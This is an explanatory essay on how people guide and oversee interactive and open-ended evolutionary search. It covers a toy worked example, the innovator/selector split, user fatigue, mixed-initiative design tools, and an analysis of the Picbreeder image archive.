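# Human roles in overseeing open-ended evolutionary and AI systems

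## Where a person can act in an evolutionary search

An evolutionary algorithm is a computer search loosely modeled on natural selection. It keeps a set of candidate solutions, lets some of them reproduce with small changes, and repeats. Most such searches have a goal and stop when they reach it. An open-ended search has no such goal and keeps producing new and varied artifacts, such as images, robot designs, programs or software agents, for as long as someone runs it. People have worked inside evolutionary searches since the 1980s, when the biologist Richard Dawkins described a program that drew branching figures and let its user choose which one to breed from. The same loop is now used in systems where a language model rewrites programs or an AI agent edits its own code, and machines do much of the work that people used to do. A person's place in the loop affects what they can influence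 and what they can check.

### One cycle with nine images

A toy program could breed striped squares, each described by eight bits: three for the hue, three for the number of stripes (zero to seven) and two for their angle. That allows 256 different squares.

The program starts by filling nine of these codes with random bits and drawing the results on the screen as the initial population. The next step, evaluation, scores the candidates. An automatic search does this with a formula called a fitness function, which might give one point per stripe. In the toy program, a person looks at the nine squares and clicks on two. By clicking, the person handles both evaluation and selection, the choice of which candidates become parents.

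Suppose the person picks 101 011 00, a blue square with three horizontal stripes, and 001 110 10, an orange one with six vertical stripes. The variation step then makes children from these two parents. Crossover cuts both codes at the same point and joins the front of one to the back of the other, so a cut after the third bit gives 101 110 10, a blue square with six vertical stripes. Mutation flips bits at random. If it turns the fourth bit of that child from 1 to 0, the child has two stripes instead of six. The program repeats these steps with different cuts and flips until it has nine new squares, and the person chooses again.

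Many systems also keep an archive of past artifacts from which later search can branch. The archive matters because nobody can tell in advance which candidates will be useful ancestors. A dull square from the third round may lead to the favourite of the twentieth. Researchers call such an artifact a stepping stone, whether or not it resembles what it led to.

Evolutionary search in which a person does part of the work is called interactive evolution. Takagi (2001) surveyed the field in *Interactive Evolutionary Computation* and defined it by its reliance on subjective human evaluation. The applications he covered range from music and graphic art to fitting hearing aids, and in all of them the fitness function is hard to write down.

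*Interactive One-Max Problem* (Cheng and Kosorukoff, 2004) describes a system similar to the toy one, in which the program controlled much of the search. Users saw sixteen flat colours, each encoded in 24 bits, with eight bits each for red, green and blue. The program applied crossover with a probability of 0.75, and mutation flipped each bit with a probability of 1/24, or one flip per mutant on average. The colours a user picked had a 90 per cent chance of being selected to reproduce, and the others had a 10 per cent chance. In the basic version, the user could move colours between a "selected" and an "unselected" panel but could not change any of these numbers.

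### Fixed goals and open-ended search

Cheng and Kosorukoff gave their users white as a target colour. They counted a colour as white when its red, green and blue values were each at least about 245 out of 255. Although people did the selecting, the search had a fixed goal, so anyone could measure a user's progress and the task had an end.

*Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) describes interactive evolution as a search in which a user replaces the objective function (the formula that a search tries to maximise) and will probably change criteria along the way. For example, someone breeding striped squares for pleasure may begin by choosing blue ones, notice in the tenth round that one looks like a flag, and start breeding flags, a goal that a formula written before the first round would not have included.

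A human selector is not enough to make a search open-ended, though. A session ends when the user is satisfied or tired. The toy program would also run out of material, since 256 squares fill only 29 screens of nine. An open-ended search needs a space of candidates that nobody will exhaust and some way to carry on after any one person leaves, as on Picbreeder, a website whose visitors bred images starting from one another's saved results. (Formal definitions of open-endedness exist as well and ask for more than this.)

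Two families of automatic methods also reduce the reliance on a single goal. One of them, novelty search, rewards candidates for differing from earlier ones. The program typically measures each new candidate's distance from its nearest neighbours in the population and the archive, and breeds from the most distant. A green square with seven diagonal stripes would therefore score well only until a few similar squares had accumulated.

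Quality-diversity search looks for many different solutions, each good of its kind. Its best-known method, MAP-Elites, divides candidates into cells by chosen features and keeps the best candidate found so far in each. With hue and stripe count as the features, the toy program would have 64 cells, and a blue square with two stripes would compete only against other blue squares with two stripes.

Novelty search and MAP-Elites both still depend on human judgement. Someone has to decide what counts as a difference. If the designer of a novelty search measures only hue, two squares of the same blue will count as identical even if their stripes differ. In MAP-Elites, someone also has to choose how to score the candidates within each cell.

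People can also use the results of such a search in their own design work, deciding for themselves what to do with them. *From Metrics to Meaning* (2024) reports a field study with 808 participants and a lab study with 12 more, in which people designed a simple two-dimensional car while looking at galleries of suggestions. Random galleries served as a control, and galleries from MAP-Elites raised participants' engagement and led to better designs.

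### Innovator and selector

Most of these arrangements can be distinguished by who makes the new candidates (the innovator) and who decides which of them reproduce (the selector). The split between human evaluation and human innovation goes back to Alexander Kosorukoff, who coined the term "human-based genetic algorithm" around 2000. (A genetic algorithm is an evolutionary algorithm that works on coded strings, like the toy program.) In *Human Based Genetic Algorithm*, Kosorukoff objected that interactive programs usually made the machine the creator and the person the critic. He believed that "humans naturally prefer to be creators rather than critics", so he let people produce new candidates as well as evaluate them.

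| System | Innovator | Selector |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | nature | nature |
| Selective breeding of plants and animals | nature | person |
| Ordinary genetic algorithm | computer | computer |
| Interactive genetic algorithm | computer | person |
| Human-based genetic algorithm | person | person |

The computer rows follow the usage of Kosorukoff and his co-author Cheng, and the biological rows extend it by analogy.

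The first human-based system was the Free Knowledge Exchange, a 1998 project in which people solved problems together by writing and recombining text. According to Cheng and Kosorukoff, it used people because nobody knew how to write a program that recombined sentences. Language models now do this routinely, so a search over text that once needed a human innovator can use a computer instead.

The colour experiment tested whether human innovation helps even where a program can do the job. In the human-based version, each colour came with a slider. For a colour produced by crossover, the slider moved the cut among its 23 possible positions; for a mutant, it shifted the pattern of flipped bits left or right. Ten people tried to reach white with and without the sliders. By the strictest of three measures of progress, they took an average of 27 generations with selection alone and 11 with sliders.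 Rounds with sliders took longer, so the saving in time was smaller, from 148 seconds to 104. Every participant worked through the conditions in the same order, with the selection-only version first in each pair, so some of the gain may be due to practice, and I would not rely on the exact ratio.

The sliders also don't fit neatly into one row of the table. People used them to adjust changes that the program had already made, and Cheng and Kosorukoff call the result a collaboration between person and computer. *Interactive Genetic Algorithms* (2025), a researcher's running notes on the subject, says that the term "interactive genetic algorithm" has no clear definition and uses it for any genetic algorithm in which people take part throughout, which would cover both of the last two rows.

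The table has no column for control over which steps run and when. Ordinary interactive evolution runs its steps in a fixed sequence and takes user input at one of them. *Guiding Designs of Self-Organizing Swarms* (2013) reports that creative users may find this tedious and frustrating. It describes an alternative that Bush and Sayama proposed in 2011, called hyperinteractive evolution, in which the user decides when to apply each operator and to what. A user of the striped-square program could then mutate one square four times in a row, cross it with another, and leave the other seven alone.

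### Eight components, and the people behind them

Boukhelifa, Bezerianos and Lutton (2018), in *Evaluation of Interactive Machine Learning Systems*, give a finer list. They characterise the human role by the component of the algorithm at which a person operates, and name eight components. Applied to the striped squares, the list comes out roughly like this:

| Component | What a person might do |
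|---|---|
| Initialisation | supply the first nine squares instead of random ones |
| Evolution | decide when to breed a new generation, start again or stop |
| Selection | pick the two parents |
| Genetic operators | choose where crossover cuts, or flip a particular bit |
| Constraints | rule out a hue |
| Local optimisation | adjust the angle of one promising square by hand |
| Genome structure variation | add bits for the width of the stripes |
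| Parameter tuning | raise the mutation rate |

"Evolution" is the vaguest entry, and control over the run as a whole is only the likeliest reading.

Their own program, EvoGraphDice, lets the user act on several of these components at once. It evolves scatterplots for people exploring a dataset with many variables. The user scores the plots from one to five with a slider and presses a button to evolve new ones, and can also restart, limit the search space or edit the evolved dimensions directly. Boukhelifa and colleagues warn that greater access may not suit non-technical users, and report that people who do tune parameters mostly do so by trial and error.

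These tasks are the visible role of humans, since the interface presents them to the user. Boukhelifa and colleagues also describe a hidden role, which they think researchers have often neglected. The system's designers decide the details of the fitness function and set the default parameter values, which adds to the "black-box" effect that users complain of.

EvoGraphDice judges plots partly by the user's scores and partly by an automatic analysis of the visual patterns in plots that the user scored highly. The designers gave the two sources equal weight by default, and the user can change the weights at any time. A user who never changes them relies on the designers' judgement of how far to trust a score.

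In the colour experiment, Cheng and Kosorukoff chose the red-green-blue code for simplicity and wrote that they would have used another for a practical tool. The choice affects what users see, because flipping a single bit can change the amount of red by 128 or by 1, depending on the bit's position. They also left out controls for brightness and for mixing colours, because some of these could have let a user reach white in one or two rounds, which would have spoiled the comparison. That is a good reason in an experiment, but it still limited what users could do, and they had no part in the decision.

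People are slow and they tire, a problem that Boukhelifa and colleagues call the "user bottleneck" and most of the literature calls user fatigue. Three remedies reduce the user's work, but each also moves some decisions out of the user's view. One shows fewer candidates over fewer generations. Another confines the search to regions the designer has judged interesting before the user sees anything. A third has the program learn from earlier votes and present only the candidates it predicts the user will like.

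### Guidance and oversight

Guidance and oversight of a search are easy to confuse. A person guides a search by giving it input that specifies what is wanted, and oversees it by checking what it is doing, with the ability to correct or stop it.

A user who picks two squares out of nine is guiding the search. Suppose the designer adds a filter, to save the user time, that removes any square with fewer than two stripes before it reaches the screen. This excludes two of the eight possible stripe counts, and with them 64 of the 256 squares. The user keeps picking, and the squares come closer to the user's taste. The screen always shows nine squares, so the user can't tell from it that any are being removed. To oversee this search, the user would need a record of the removed squares and a way to switch the filter off. An engineer who read that record and removed the filter would have overseen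 the search without choosing any parents.

The ten people in the colour experiment were in much the same position as that user. None had a background in evolutionary computation, and Cheng and Kosorukoff suppose, without having tested it, that none understood the underlying mechanism. On average, they still steered the search to white.

People can even guide a system without knowing it, because some programs infer feedback from what people do for their own purposes. Boukhelifa and colleagues reviewed 19 interactive machine-learning systems published between 2012 and 2017. Eight relied on explicit feedback, such as ratings and labels, seven relied on this implicit kind, and four combined the two. The review cites Endert and colleagues, who built one of these systems for analysing text, for the view that such a system has succeeded when its users forget they are feeding an algorithm and think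 only about their task. That aim is sensible for an analyst reading documents, but an overseer has to keep the algorithm in mind.

EvoGraphDice uses colour to show how it has interpreted the user's scores, so the user can correct any misinterpretation. Most of the systems in the review gave some similar feedback. Boukhelifa and colleagues argue that evaluations should specifically test whether users understand the changes a system makes on its own and where its suggestions come from.

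The person in front of the nine squares can close the program, which is one of an overseer's powers. But users of interactive evolution normally stop because they like what they have or are tired, and a fault that doesn't appear on the screen gives them no reason to stop.

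## How published systems have divided the work between people and machines

In most published systems of interactive evolution, the person picks parents and the program does everything else. Some designers have removed the need to pick by inferring people's choices from their behaviour or by asking them for a few settings. Others have asked people to contribute their own designs. These arrangements differ in what the person sees and how often they have to act, which affects how long people are willing to continue.

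### Picking every parent

Dawkins's program produces branching figures he called biomorphs, which have genes for the number and angles of their branches. Takagi, who dates the field from this work, describes a loop of two operations, in which the user selects figures and the program mutates their genes. The program can produce each new generation only after the user chooses, and only those choices direct the search. Dawkins arrived at several insect-like shapes this way.

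In *Artificial Evolution for Computer Graphics* (1991), the computer artist Karl Sims took the method further by breeding three-dimensional plants and abstract images on a supercomputer. His plants had 21 numerical genes, which controlled traits such as how fast a segment grew and when it put out buds. To make a child, the program copied the parent's genes, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Each gene typically had a 0.2 probability of being changed by a random amount between −0.4 and 0.4. At that rate, a child differed from its parent in about four genes (21 × 0.2 = 4.2).

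Each image's genetic code was a formula that calculated the colour of each pixel from its coordinates. Mutation could change a number in the formula or replace one function with another, such as an absolute value with a cosine. It could also make the whole formula an input to a new function, so formulas could grow longer over generations.

In each generation of Sims's system, the user saw a grid of 20 to 40 candidates and picked one or two as parents. Sims reports that acceptable plants typically took 5 to 20 generations and that interesting images often took at least 10 to 40. Users could breed towards a goal or follow whatever looked interesting. Most gave up trying to understand why a formula produced its image, and Sims saw it as a strength of the method that they didn't need to. That suits an artist, but it means the user can check only the picture.

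The program also did some of the selection. It estimated how long each formula would take to compute and discarded the slow ones before display, making new offspring until it had enough fast ones. This kept the wait short, but the user never saw the pictures from slow formulas, some of which might have been good.

Users could save a formula and breed from it later. Sims calls one image in his paper "extinct" because he bred it before he had finished the part of the program that saved formulas.

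### Inferring choices from behaviour

Galactic Arms Race is a video game in which players fly spaceships and collect weapons that the program has evolved. A small neural network controls the pattern of particles that each weapon sprays. Firing a weapon counts as a vote for it, so players may vote many times a minute without seeing a selection screen or being asked to rate anything. The program breeds new weapons from the ones that players favour.

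According to *Collaborative Neuroevolution Overview*, the game attracted over 1,000 players in two months and evolved 379,081 weapons, an average of at most 379 per player. The same overview reports that Petalz, a game whose players deliberately breed flowers and trade the seeds, had over 1,900 users and 38,646 evolved flowers, or about 20 per user. The gap fits the idea that people will make far more choices when choosing takes no extra effort, but it doesn't measure the effect of implicit voting, because the games had different players and different things to breed.

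These votes are harder to interpret than a click on a picture, though. A player may keep firing a weapon because it is powerful, it looks good or nothing better has turned up. Shot counts don't show which reason applies, so the program may breed for power when the player cares about looks.

### Setting the conditions

In the game NERO, the player trains a team of simulated robots for combat. The player decides what behaviour to reward and what enemies and obstacles the team will meet, but doesn't pick which robots reproduce. The program evolves the networks that control the robots while the player watches. If the team learns to attack but walks into walls, the player can add walls to the exercise. The player decides when to step in, and a single change affects every robot in training. *Collaborative Neuroevolution Overview* notes as a limitation that players couldn't build on one another's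 teams.

Systems for composing music and scheduling nurses have divided the work in similar ways. The Japanese version of Takagi's survey describes Vox Populi, a composing program whose fitness function scores qualities such as how well the notes harmonise. The user adjusts the function's parameters with five on-screen controls while listening to the music. In a scheduling system for nurses, a genetic algorithm draws up the timetable using a given fitness function. A head nurse reads the result and, if something in it is unacceptable, adds a constraint and restarts the search. She acts only once per run and sees only the finished timetable, not the rejected candidates.

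A person who sets conditions does the same amount of work whether the program evaluates ten candidates or ten thousand, but they have to express what they want as a reward, a parameter or a rule. Interactive evolution began with tasks where people find this hard, and the head nurse discovers some of her requirements only when a timetable violates them.

### Supplying and editing designs

People can also make the candidates, as they did in the Free Knowledge Exchange, a system of questions and answers. Takagi describes writing an answer that combines earlier ones as crossover, writing a new one as mutation, and the number of participants interested in an answer as its fitness. Participants did all this whenever they visited, which left little for the computer to do.

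TechnoSphere, which Jane Prophet and Gordon Shelley launched in 1995, reversed the usual split in interactive evolution by having people design the creatures and leaving the rest to a simulation. *WebAL Comes of Age*, by Taylor, Auerbach and colleagues, describes how users assembled a creature from a limited range of body parts on a website and released it into a virtual world. Ecological rules then governed its interactions with other creatures, and the population peaked at 90,000 in 1996. Users made no decisions after the release. They received only emails about key events and, on request, a "postcard" of the creature in its surroundings.

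In mixed-initiative design, a person and a program both work on the same artifact. Liapis, Smith and Shaker, in *Mixed-initiative content creation*, survey tools of this kind for making video games. They count interactive evolution as one form of it, but they also describe tools closer to computer-aided design, in which the person draws something and the program checks it and proposes alternatives:

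| Tool | Product | What the person does | What the program does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanagra | levels for platform games | places pieces of a level, pins some in place and changes the pacing | fills in the rest without moving pinned pieces, and ensures that a player can finish the level |
| Sentient Sketchbook | game maps | draws a rough map | tests the map and evolves alternatives from it as the person works |
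| Ropossum | puzzles for the game *Cut the Rope* | designs all or part of a level and marks what must stay | evolves the rest and plays the level to check that it has a solution |

Users of these tools see a single design on the screen, and they can change it without waiting for a new generation or ignore the program's suggestions. In Sentient Sketchbook, some suggestions score well on a property such as balance between the players, and others come from a form of novelty search that rewards distance from the user's current sketch.

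Liapis and colleagues use an earlier distinction between choosing the problem, when to act, and how to solve the problem. In most of the tools they know of, the program shares only the decision about when to act, by responding or making suggestions during the work. The person makes the other two decisions, which the program generally can't override. The person therefore has much more control than a user of Biomorphs. However, Liapis and colleagues add that designers of such tools have hardly explored how a program might explain its actions, and a user who can't find out why a suggestion appeared can only accept it or turn it down.

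In all these systems, the designer decides in advance what people do and what the machine does. *User-System Cooperative Evolutionary Computation (CEUS)* describes interactive evolution generally in the same way, and proposes a method that lets the user change the division during the search. When the program takes over, it predicts the user's evaluations.

### User fatigue

Takagi calls fatigue the biggest remaining problem of interactive evolution, because the person works with a computer that never tires. He says a run is usually limited to 10 or 20 generations. Each generation is also small, because all its candidates have to fit on one screen. Sounds and films make the problem worse, because the user has to play them one at a time and compare each with a memory of the others.

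A user who sees 15 candidates per generation for 20 generations inspects 300 candidates. At an assumed five seconds each, that takes 25 minutes. Sims says automatic genetic algorithms normally use populations of 100 to 1,000 or more, so 20 generations could produce 20,000 candidates. At the same pace, a person working eight hours a day would need about three and a half days to inspect them all. A fast automatic evaluator can score a million candidates, which the same person would need about 174 working days to inspect.

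Takagi also gives reasons why short searches can be enough. A user who wants a pleasant image or a car of a certain style will accept anything in a fairly large region of the search space, and evolutionary search tends to make good progress in its early generations. People's ratings also drift during a session, but in simulations based on measured drift, this had little influence on the search.

Of the 252 entries in his table of research by topic, 44 concern ways to make the user's work lighter or shorter. (A paper on several topics counts once for each.) He groups the remedies under six headings:

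| Remedy | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coarser ratings | The user rates on five or seven levels instead of 100. | Users tired significantly less. In simulation, the lost precision mattered only after tens or hundreds of generations. |
| Predicted ratings | The program learns from past ratings and displays candidates in their predicted order. | The predictions did well in simulation, but a test with people showed no significant drop in fatigue. |
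| Easier comparison of sounds | The best sound so far stays available for replay. | This worked significantly better than the usual display. |
| Faster early progress | The program fits a simple curve to the scores to estimate where the optimum lies. | The search sped up on seven benchmark problems, but a test on drawing faces showed no significant drop in fatigue. |
| Alternation with automatic search | A person evaluates only every 100th generation. | Takagi reports no test of fatigue. |
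| Active intervention | The user locks a facial feature that already looks right, so that variation leaves it alone. | Each step took 30 per cent longer, but the search finished sooner and came significantly closer to the target face. |

Prediction and curve-fitting both looked good in simulation but did not measurably reduce users' fatigue. Takagi attributes the difficulty with prediction to users rating candidates relative to the others on the screen. A high score from an early generation may therefore mean something different from a high score now, and a program that learns from both learns partly from noise. Letting users lock a feature gave them more to do at each step but still helped. Takagi thinks that taking an active part also motivates people.

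In a stronger form of intervention, the user sees a two-dimensional map of all the candidates and their scores and points to where the best solution seems to lie. The program then adds a candidate from there. On benchmark functions, this kind of search with 20 candidates converged about as well as an ordinary search with 100 to 1,000. However, a formula determined the scores in these problems, so the result reflects people's ability to read the map rather than their taste.

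Many people can also share the work. In 1994 a website called International Interactive Genetic Art began collecting ratings of evolved images from its visitors and used the average as each image's fitness. Taylor and colleagues report that its successor ran for nearly 4,000 generations of ten images each. That is almost 40,000 images, as many as in over 130 of the 300-candidate sessions above. Averaging gives a poor score to an image that a few visitors love and most dislike. Picbreeder avoided this by letting each visitor branch off from other people's images.

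Early generations are often dull, which makes it hard to attract volunteers. *Collaborative Neuroevolution Overview* suggests paying people on a site such as Amazon Mechanical Turk to breed the first simple shapes into something more complex, so that volunteers start with better material. Other researchers have used a trained model to do the judging, which avoids human fatigue.

### What the encoding allows

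Fatigue limits how many candidates a person can judge, and the range of possible candidates depends on the encoding, the rule that turns a genetic code into an artifact. Sims recognised that however long someone bred his plants, their 21 genes could never produce one that needed another gene. He used formulas for the images partly to avoid such a limit, but the formulas could still draw only on the functions he had put in the list.

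Grbic, Palm and colleagues (2020), in *EvoCraft*, faced the problem in Minecraft, a game whose world is made of blocks. They encoded each structure as a small neural network. The program gave the network each position in a box of space, and the network's output determined whether that position stayed empty or held a block, and of which type. In the interactive version, the user picked one favourite in every generation, which received a fitness of 1 while all the others received 0. Structures below a minimum size also received 0, and the user never saw them.

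In Grbic and colleagues' study, one of the researchers made the selections in four runs of 30 generations. In three runs the task was to choose whatever looked most interesting, and in the fourth it was to build a waterfall. They write that the resulting objects are more informative about the encoding "than about the process of interactive evolution itself".

Their own variations on the network help to explain this. In one version, they replaced the network's standard mathematical functions with others, such as sines and bell curves, to encourage symmetry. Such a change affects which shapes the user can choose from. If a run ends with a symmetrical tower, the user may have preferred symmetry, or the network may have produced little else. Further runs with the same encoding but randomly chosen parents would help distinguish these explanations.

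The waterfall run is some evidence that the person's choices also affected the results. The researcher kept picking structures that contained water, and the search settled on objects resembling waterfalls. But this was a single run by someone who knew the system, and it could succeed only because water was one of the available blocks.

Grbic and colleagues also tried the neural-network encoding in an automatic search for a machine that moves. The best results shifted their centre of mass by 0.2 of a block and then stopped, while a simple flying machine of known design covers 17 blocks in the same ten seconds. The small population of ten and the reliance on a single fitness score may also have contributed to the failure. Still, a person choosing among those candidates would have had no flying machine to pick.

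Mixed-initiative tools have the same limitation in a milder form. Liapis and colleagues observe that in every tool, the way the generator works shapes what people can create, perhaps without the tool's makers intending it. In their view, the program must be able to generate anything that a person can make with the tool. A designer using Tanagra can overrule any suggestion, but only by using the parts Tanagra provides.

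### Comparing the arrangements

These systems show that each way of dividing the work is feasible. A game can evolve its weapons from the way people play, and thousands of strangers can rate images for one shared search. The published accounts provide much less evidence about which arrangement works better. The systems differ in their artifacts, users and criteria for success, so Sims's images and the weapons of Galactic Arms Race cannot be compared on a common scale. Published systems are also likely to be those that worked, so every arrangement may look more dependable than it is.

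In 2001, Takagi urged his colleagues to test their systems on users and analyse the results statistically, even in the arts, where such measurement might seem out of place. One test in his survey compared interactive evolution with manual control. Participants used three lights to give a computer-generated woman a particular look, either adjusting the lights by hand or choosing among evolved settings. Evolution significantly helped people with little or no experience of lighting design, but it did not significantly help experienced designers, who knew what they wanted and could set the lights directly.

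## The Picbreeder archive as a record of what people's choices produced

A University of Central Florida group led by the computer scientist Kenneth Stanley opened the picture-breeding website Picbreeder to the public in August 2007, and it closed around 2016. The site kept each published picture with its ancestry, so researchers can trace what many people produced by choosing what they liked, without a shared goal.

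### Pictures drawn by networks

Each picture on Picbreeder is the output of a small network called a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN). The program draws the picture one pixel at a time, giving the network the pixel's horizontal position x, vertical position y and distance d from the centre. The network returns a hue, a saturation and a brightness for that pixel.

Each node in the network adds up its weighted inputs, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the result on. *Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011) lists the functions as sine, cosine, Gaussian (a bell curve), sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) and identity, which leaves a number unchanged. Suppose the brightness is the bell curve e^(−x²), with x running from −1 at the left edge to 1 at the right. Pixels at x = −0.5 and x = 0.5 both get a brightness of 0.78, the centre gets 1 and the edges get 0.37. The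 picture is a bright vertical band that fades equally towards both edges. A sine of y would give horizontal stripes, and a larger weight on y would make them narrower.

Both sides of a symmetrical picture can come from the same function, so changing a single weight can alter both. For example, one mutation might widen both eyes of a face.

The networks evolve through NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), which starts with very small networks and enlarges them over generations. *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation* (Woolley and Stanley, 2011) reports that the first networks on Picbreeder had five connections and one hidden node (a node between the inputs and the outputs).

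*The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System* (Huizinga, Stanley and Clune, 2017) describes how the program makes a child. It may replace any weight with a random number drawn from a bell curve centred on the old weight. It also occasionally adds a connection between two nodes or inserts a new node into an existing connection. If the user picks several parents, the program can also combine their networks. Every node and connection keeps an identifying number from its first appearance, so the program can line up networks of different sizes. The child inherits each shared part from one parent at random, along with all the parts that only one parent has.

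Sims's plants had a fixed set of 21 genes, but a Picbreeder network can keep growing. By 2010, the average published picture came from a network of about 50 nodes and 147 connections. A larger network does not necessarily draw a more interesting picture, however. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes the vast majority of the pictures such networks can draw as uninterpretable blobs.

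### Breeding, publishing and branching

A user of Picbreeder saw 15 pictures, selected one to 14 of them and pressed "Evolve" to get 15 offspring. An advanced mode let the user return to an earlier generation, change the strength of mutation, or vary only the colours or only the underlying shapes. A separate viewer showed the network that generated a picture and let people change its weights and functions by hand, so they could learn more about how a picture worked than Sims's users could.

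When users were satisfied with a picture, they published it, usually with a tag such as "Face" or "Fish". Other people could then rate it or branch from it. To start a branch, the program copied the picture's network and filled the first screen with mutated offspring. The original stayed in the archive, so several people could evolve it differently without affecting one another's work.

Picbreeder used branching to counter user fatigue. When one person stopped after a few generations, someone else could continue from their picture. In an example from Secretan and colleagues, a landscape took 40 generations to breed from scratch. A user who branched from it needed only 14 to produce a different landscape, because the first already had a shoreline and a skyline.

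The Living Image Project, a similar website that ran from 2006 to 2007, pooled its users' votes, waiting for 300 before breeding each new generation. After 14 months and 8,346 votes, it had reached only 25 generations. Picbreeder needed one person's selection to breed a new generation.

### What users had bred by 2010

By August 2010, Picbreeder had received over 85,000 visits and held over 7,500 published pictures, the product of more than 155,000 selections. Over 500 people had registered. Anonymous visitors contributed 15.5 per cent of the pictures, and the site's makers had bred 827 themselves. Of all the pictures, 88.1 per cent were branches from earlier ones. Secretan and colleagues give these averages per published picture:

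| Measure | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Generations in the session that produced it | 20.31 | 11 |
| Generations including all its ancestors | 151.16 | 135 |
| Ancestor sessions | 9.75 | 7 |
| Ratings received | 1.37 | 1 |
| Users who branched from it | 0.27 | 0 |

The typical session was no longer than the 10 to 20 generations that Takagi considered normal for one person. Lineages grew long because users continued from pictures that had already been bred. Breeding each of the 7,500 pictures separately, at 151 generations apiece, would have taken more than 1.1 million generations. Sessions averaging 20 generations add up to only about 150,000, so each generation was, on average, part of the lineage of more than seven pictures.

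A later research dataset contains 9,758 published pictures with their ancestry. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median session in this dataset was still 11 generations and that 70.9 per cent of sessions ended within 20. The longest session ran to 765 generations.

Branching produced longer lineages on Picbreeder, but it is less clear that longer lineages led to better pictures. Secretan and colleagues report that only 1.97 per cent of the 763 pictures in the site's top-rated category had taken 20 generations or fewer, counting those of their ancestors. The rest averaged about 154 generations, which a single user would probably not have reached. But the average for all published pictures was 151, so the top-rated pictures did not have unusually long lineages. The correlation between a picture's total generations and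 its average rating was 0.088, which means length accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation in ratings. Many pictures had only one rating, however, and the resulting noise would hide part of any real relationship.

A small group of users did much of the breeding. One user published over 2,500 pictures, about a third of the archive at the time, and the ten most prolific users published over half of the top-rated ones. Registered users published an average of 26.52 pictures each. Judging by the total number of pictures they contributed, that average probably covers only about 240 people, so more than half of those who signed up would have published nothing. Active users influenced an average of 2.30 others through branching, but the median was zero.

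### From a face to a car

The best-known lineage on Picbreeder led to a car. In *The Picbreeder Experiment*, a set of slides from 2014, Stanley explains that he branched from an alien-like face bred by another user because he wanted more alien faces. While he was selecting parents, the eyes moved down the picture and began to look like wheels, so he started choosing the most car-like offspring instead. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, he had a recognisable car soon afterwards. Quanta Magazine (2019) describes the result as a sports car.

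The alien face was a stepping stone to the car. Its two matching round eyes could become the wheels of a car seen from the side, and once they were in the right place, selection could work on the body around them. The person who bred the face was not thinking of cars, and someone who wanted a car would have had little reason to start from an alien. Stanley himself had a different aim until a random mutation moved the eyes.

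The dataset also contains a published car lineage that Earle and colleagues describe as changing from a face to an eye, a frog and finally a car. This may be Stanley's car, with the alien given another name, or it may be a different car. Either way, a user who compared each picture with a car would have seen little progress until late in the lineage. The Skull, another well-known Picbreeder image, took 74 generations to evolve. Woolley and Stanley say that its ancestors resembled a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and that users chose them for their own appeal.

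One route to the car went through an alien face, but that doesn't establish Stanley's conclusion that the only way to find the car was by not looking for it. Other routes may exist, and a person who wanted a car could have searched the archive for pictures with two circles. Picbreeder's breeding tips encouraged this kind of foresight by suggesting binoculars as a starting point for a face, because the circles could become eyes. A user might plan one such step, but planning the whole route would have required knowing which pictures other people would publish and which mutations would occur.

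Stanley also says that the stepping stones to the site's top images almost never resembled those images. Yet Secretan and colleagues print a lineage of eight pictures that are all faces, each more elaborate than the last. The archive evidently contains both kinds of lineage, and the surprising ones are more interesting to retell. A count across all 9,758 pictures would be stronger evidence than selected striking examples.

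Woolley and Stanley report from experience with the site that people who set out to breed a particular thing, such as a butterfly, usually failed, while beginners who started without expectations often found an appealing picture within 10 to 30 generations. But the beginners would do better even if having a goal did no harm, because any attractive picture counted as a success for them, while someone trying to breed a butterfly succeeded only by getting one.

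The car has been influential more for the ideas it inspired than as evidence. Stanley said that none of his theory would exist if he had not bred the car (University of Central Florida, 2015). Breeding it led him to conceive novelty search, which he then developed with Joel Lehman.

### Changes inside the networks

By choosing pictures, users also changed how the networks would respond to later mutations. Huizinga and colleagues altered the networks' weights and found that in some networks, a single change affected a meaningful feature of the picture and left the rest intact. Kumar and colleagues give the example of an apple whose size could vary separately from the angle of its stem. Few users would have selected for this deliberately, but a network that tends to produce usable variations gives its user better offspring to choose from, so such networks may have been more likely to survive.

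Huizinga and colleagues found that Picbreeder networks were more modular and hierarchical than expected by chance. Pictures with better-organised networks also tended to have more descendants. But the number of descendants is a noisy measure of quality. They caution that a picture may have had many more descendants than a similar one because it spent a long time on the front page. Researchers still use these networks. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), for example, displays what each hidden node contributes to a Picbreeder butterfly.

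### How the site steered its users

Nobody could look through thousands of pictures before choosing where to start, so what the site displayed affected what people bred. The front page showed the top-rated, most branched and best new pictures, along with a selection called "Editor's Picks". A picture needed at least three ratings averaging 3.0 or more to enter the top-rated category, but the "best new" list required only the average, so one favourable rating could make a new picture eligible for the front page, where more people would see and rate it.

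Secretan and colleagues found that top-rated pictures had an average of 0.37 children that were also top-rated, compared with 0.09 for pictures overall. They take this as a justification for promoting promising designs. But about four times as many users branched from top-rated pictures (an average of 1.09 per picture, compared with 0.27). Since top-rated pictures also had about four times as many top-rated children, the extra attention could explain the whole difference.

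The designers knew that popularity could narrow the search, so they kept every published picture available and showed eight random ones each time the front page loaded. This precaution was sensible because most top-rated pictures did not have top-rated parents.

The site's tips also advised users to branch from complex pictures if they wanted detail right away, to watch for surprising transformations and to spend time on long lineages. A ranking rewarded people whose recent pictures had entered the top-rated category. When users branched often or changed direction halfway through a session, they were partly following the site's advice. The people who ran Picbreeder influenced which pictures had another chance to be bred and how users thought about breeding, though they set no target picture.

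### One archive and no control group

The archive is good evidence that people without a common goal can reach recognisable pictures in a space that is mostly blobs. Secretan and colleagues also provide some evidence that the users' choices mattered. They bred pictures by selecting parents at random, for about as many generations as real Picbreeder images took. The results had more structure than random pixels but did not resemble anything familiar. The comparison was informal, and the researchers judged resemblance by eye.

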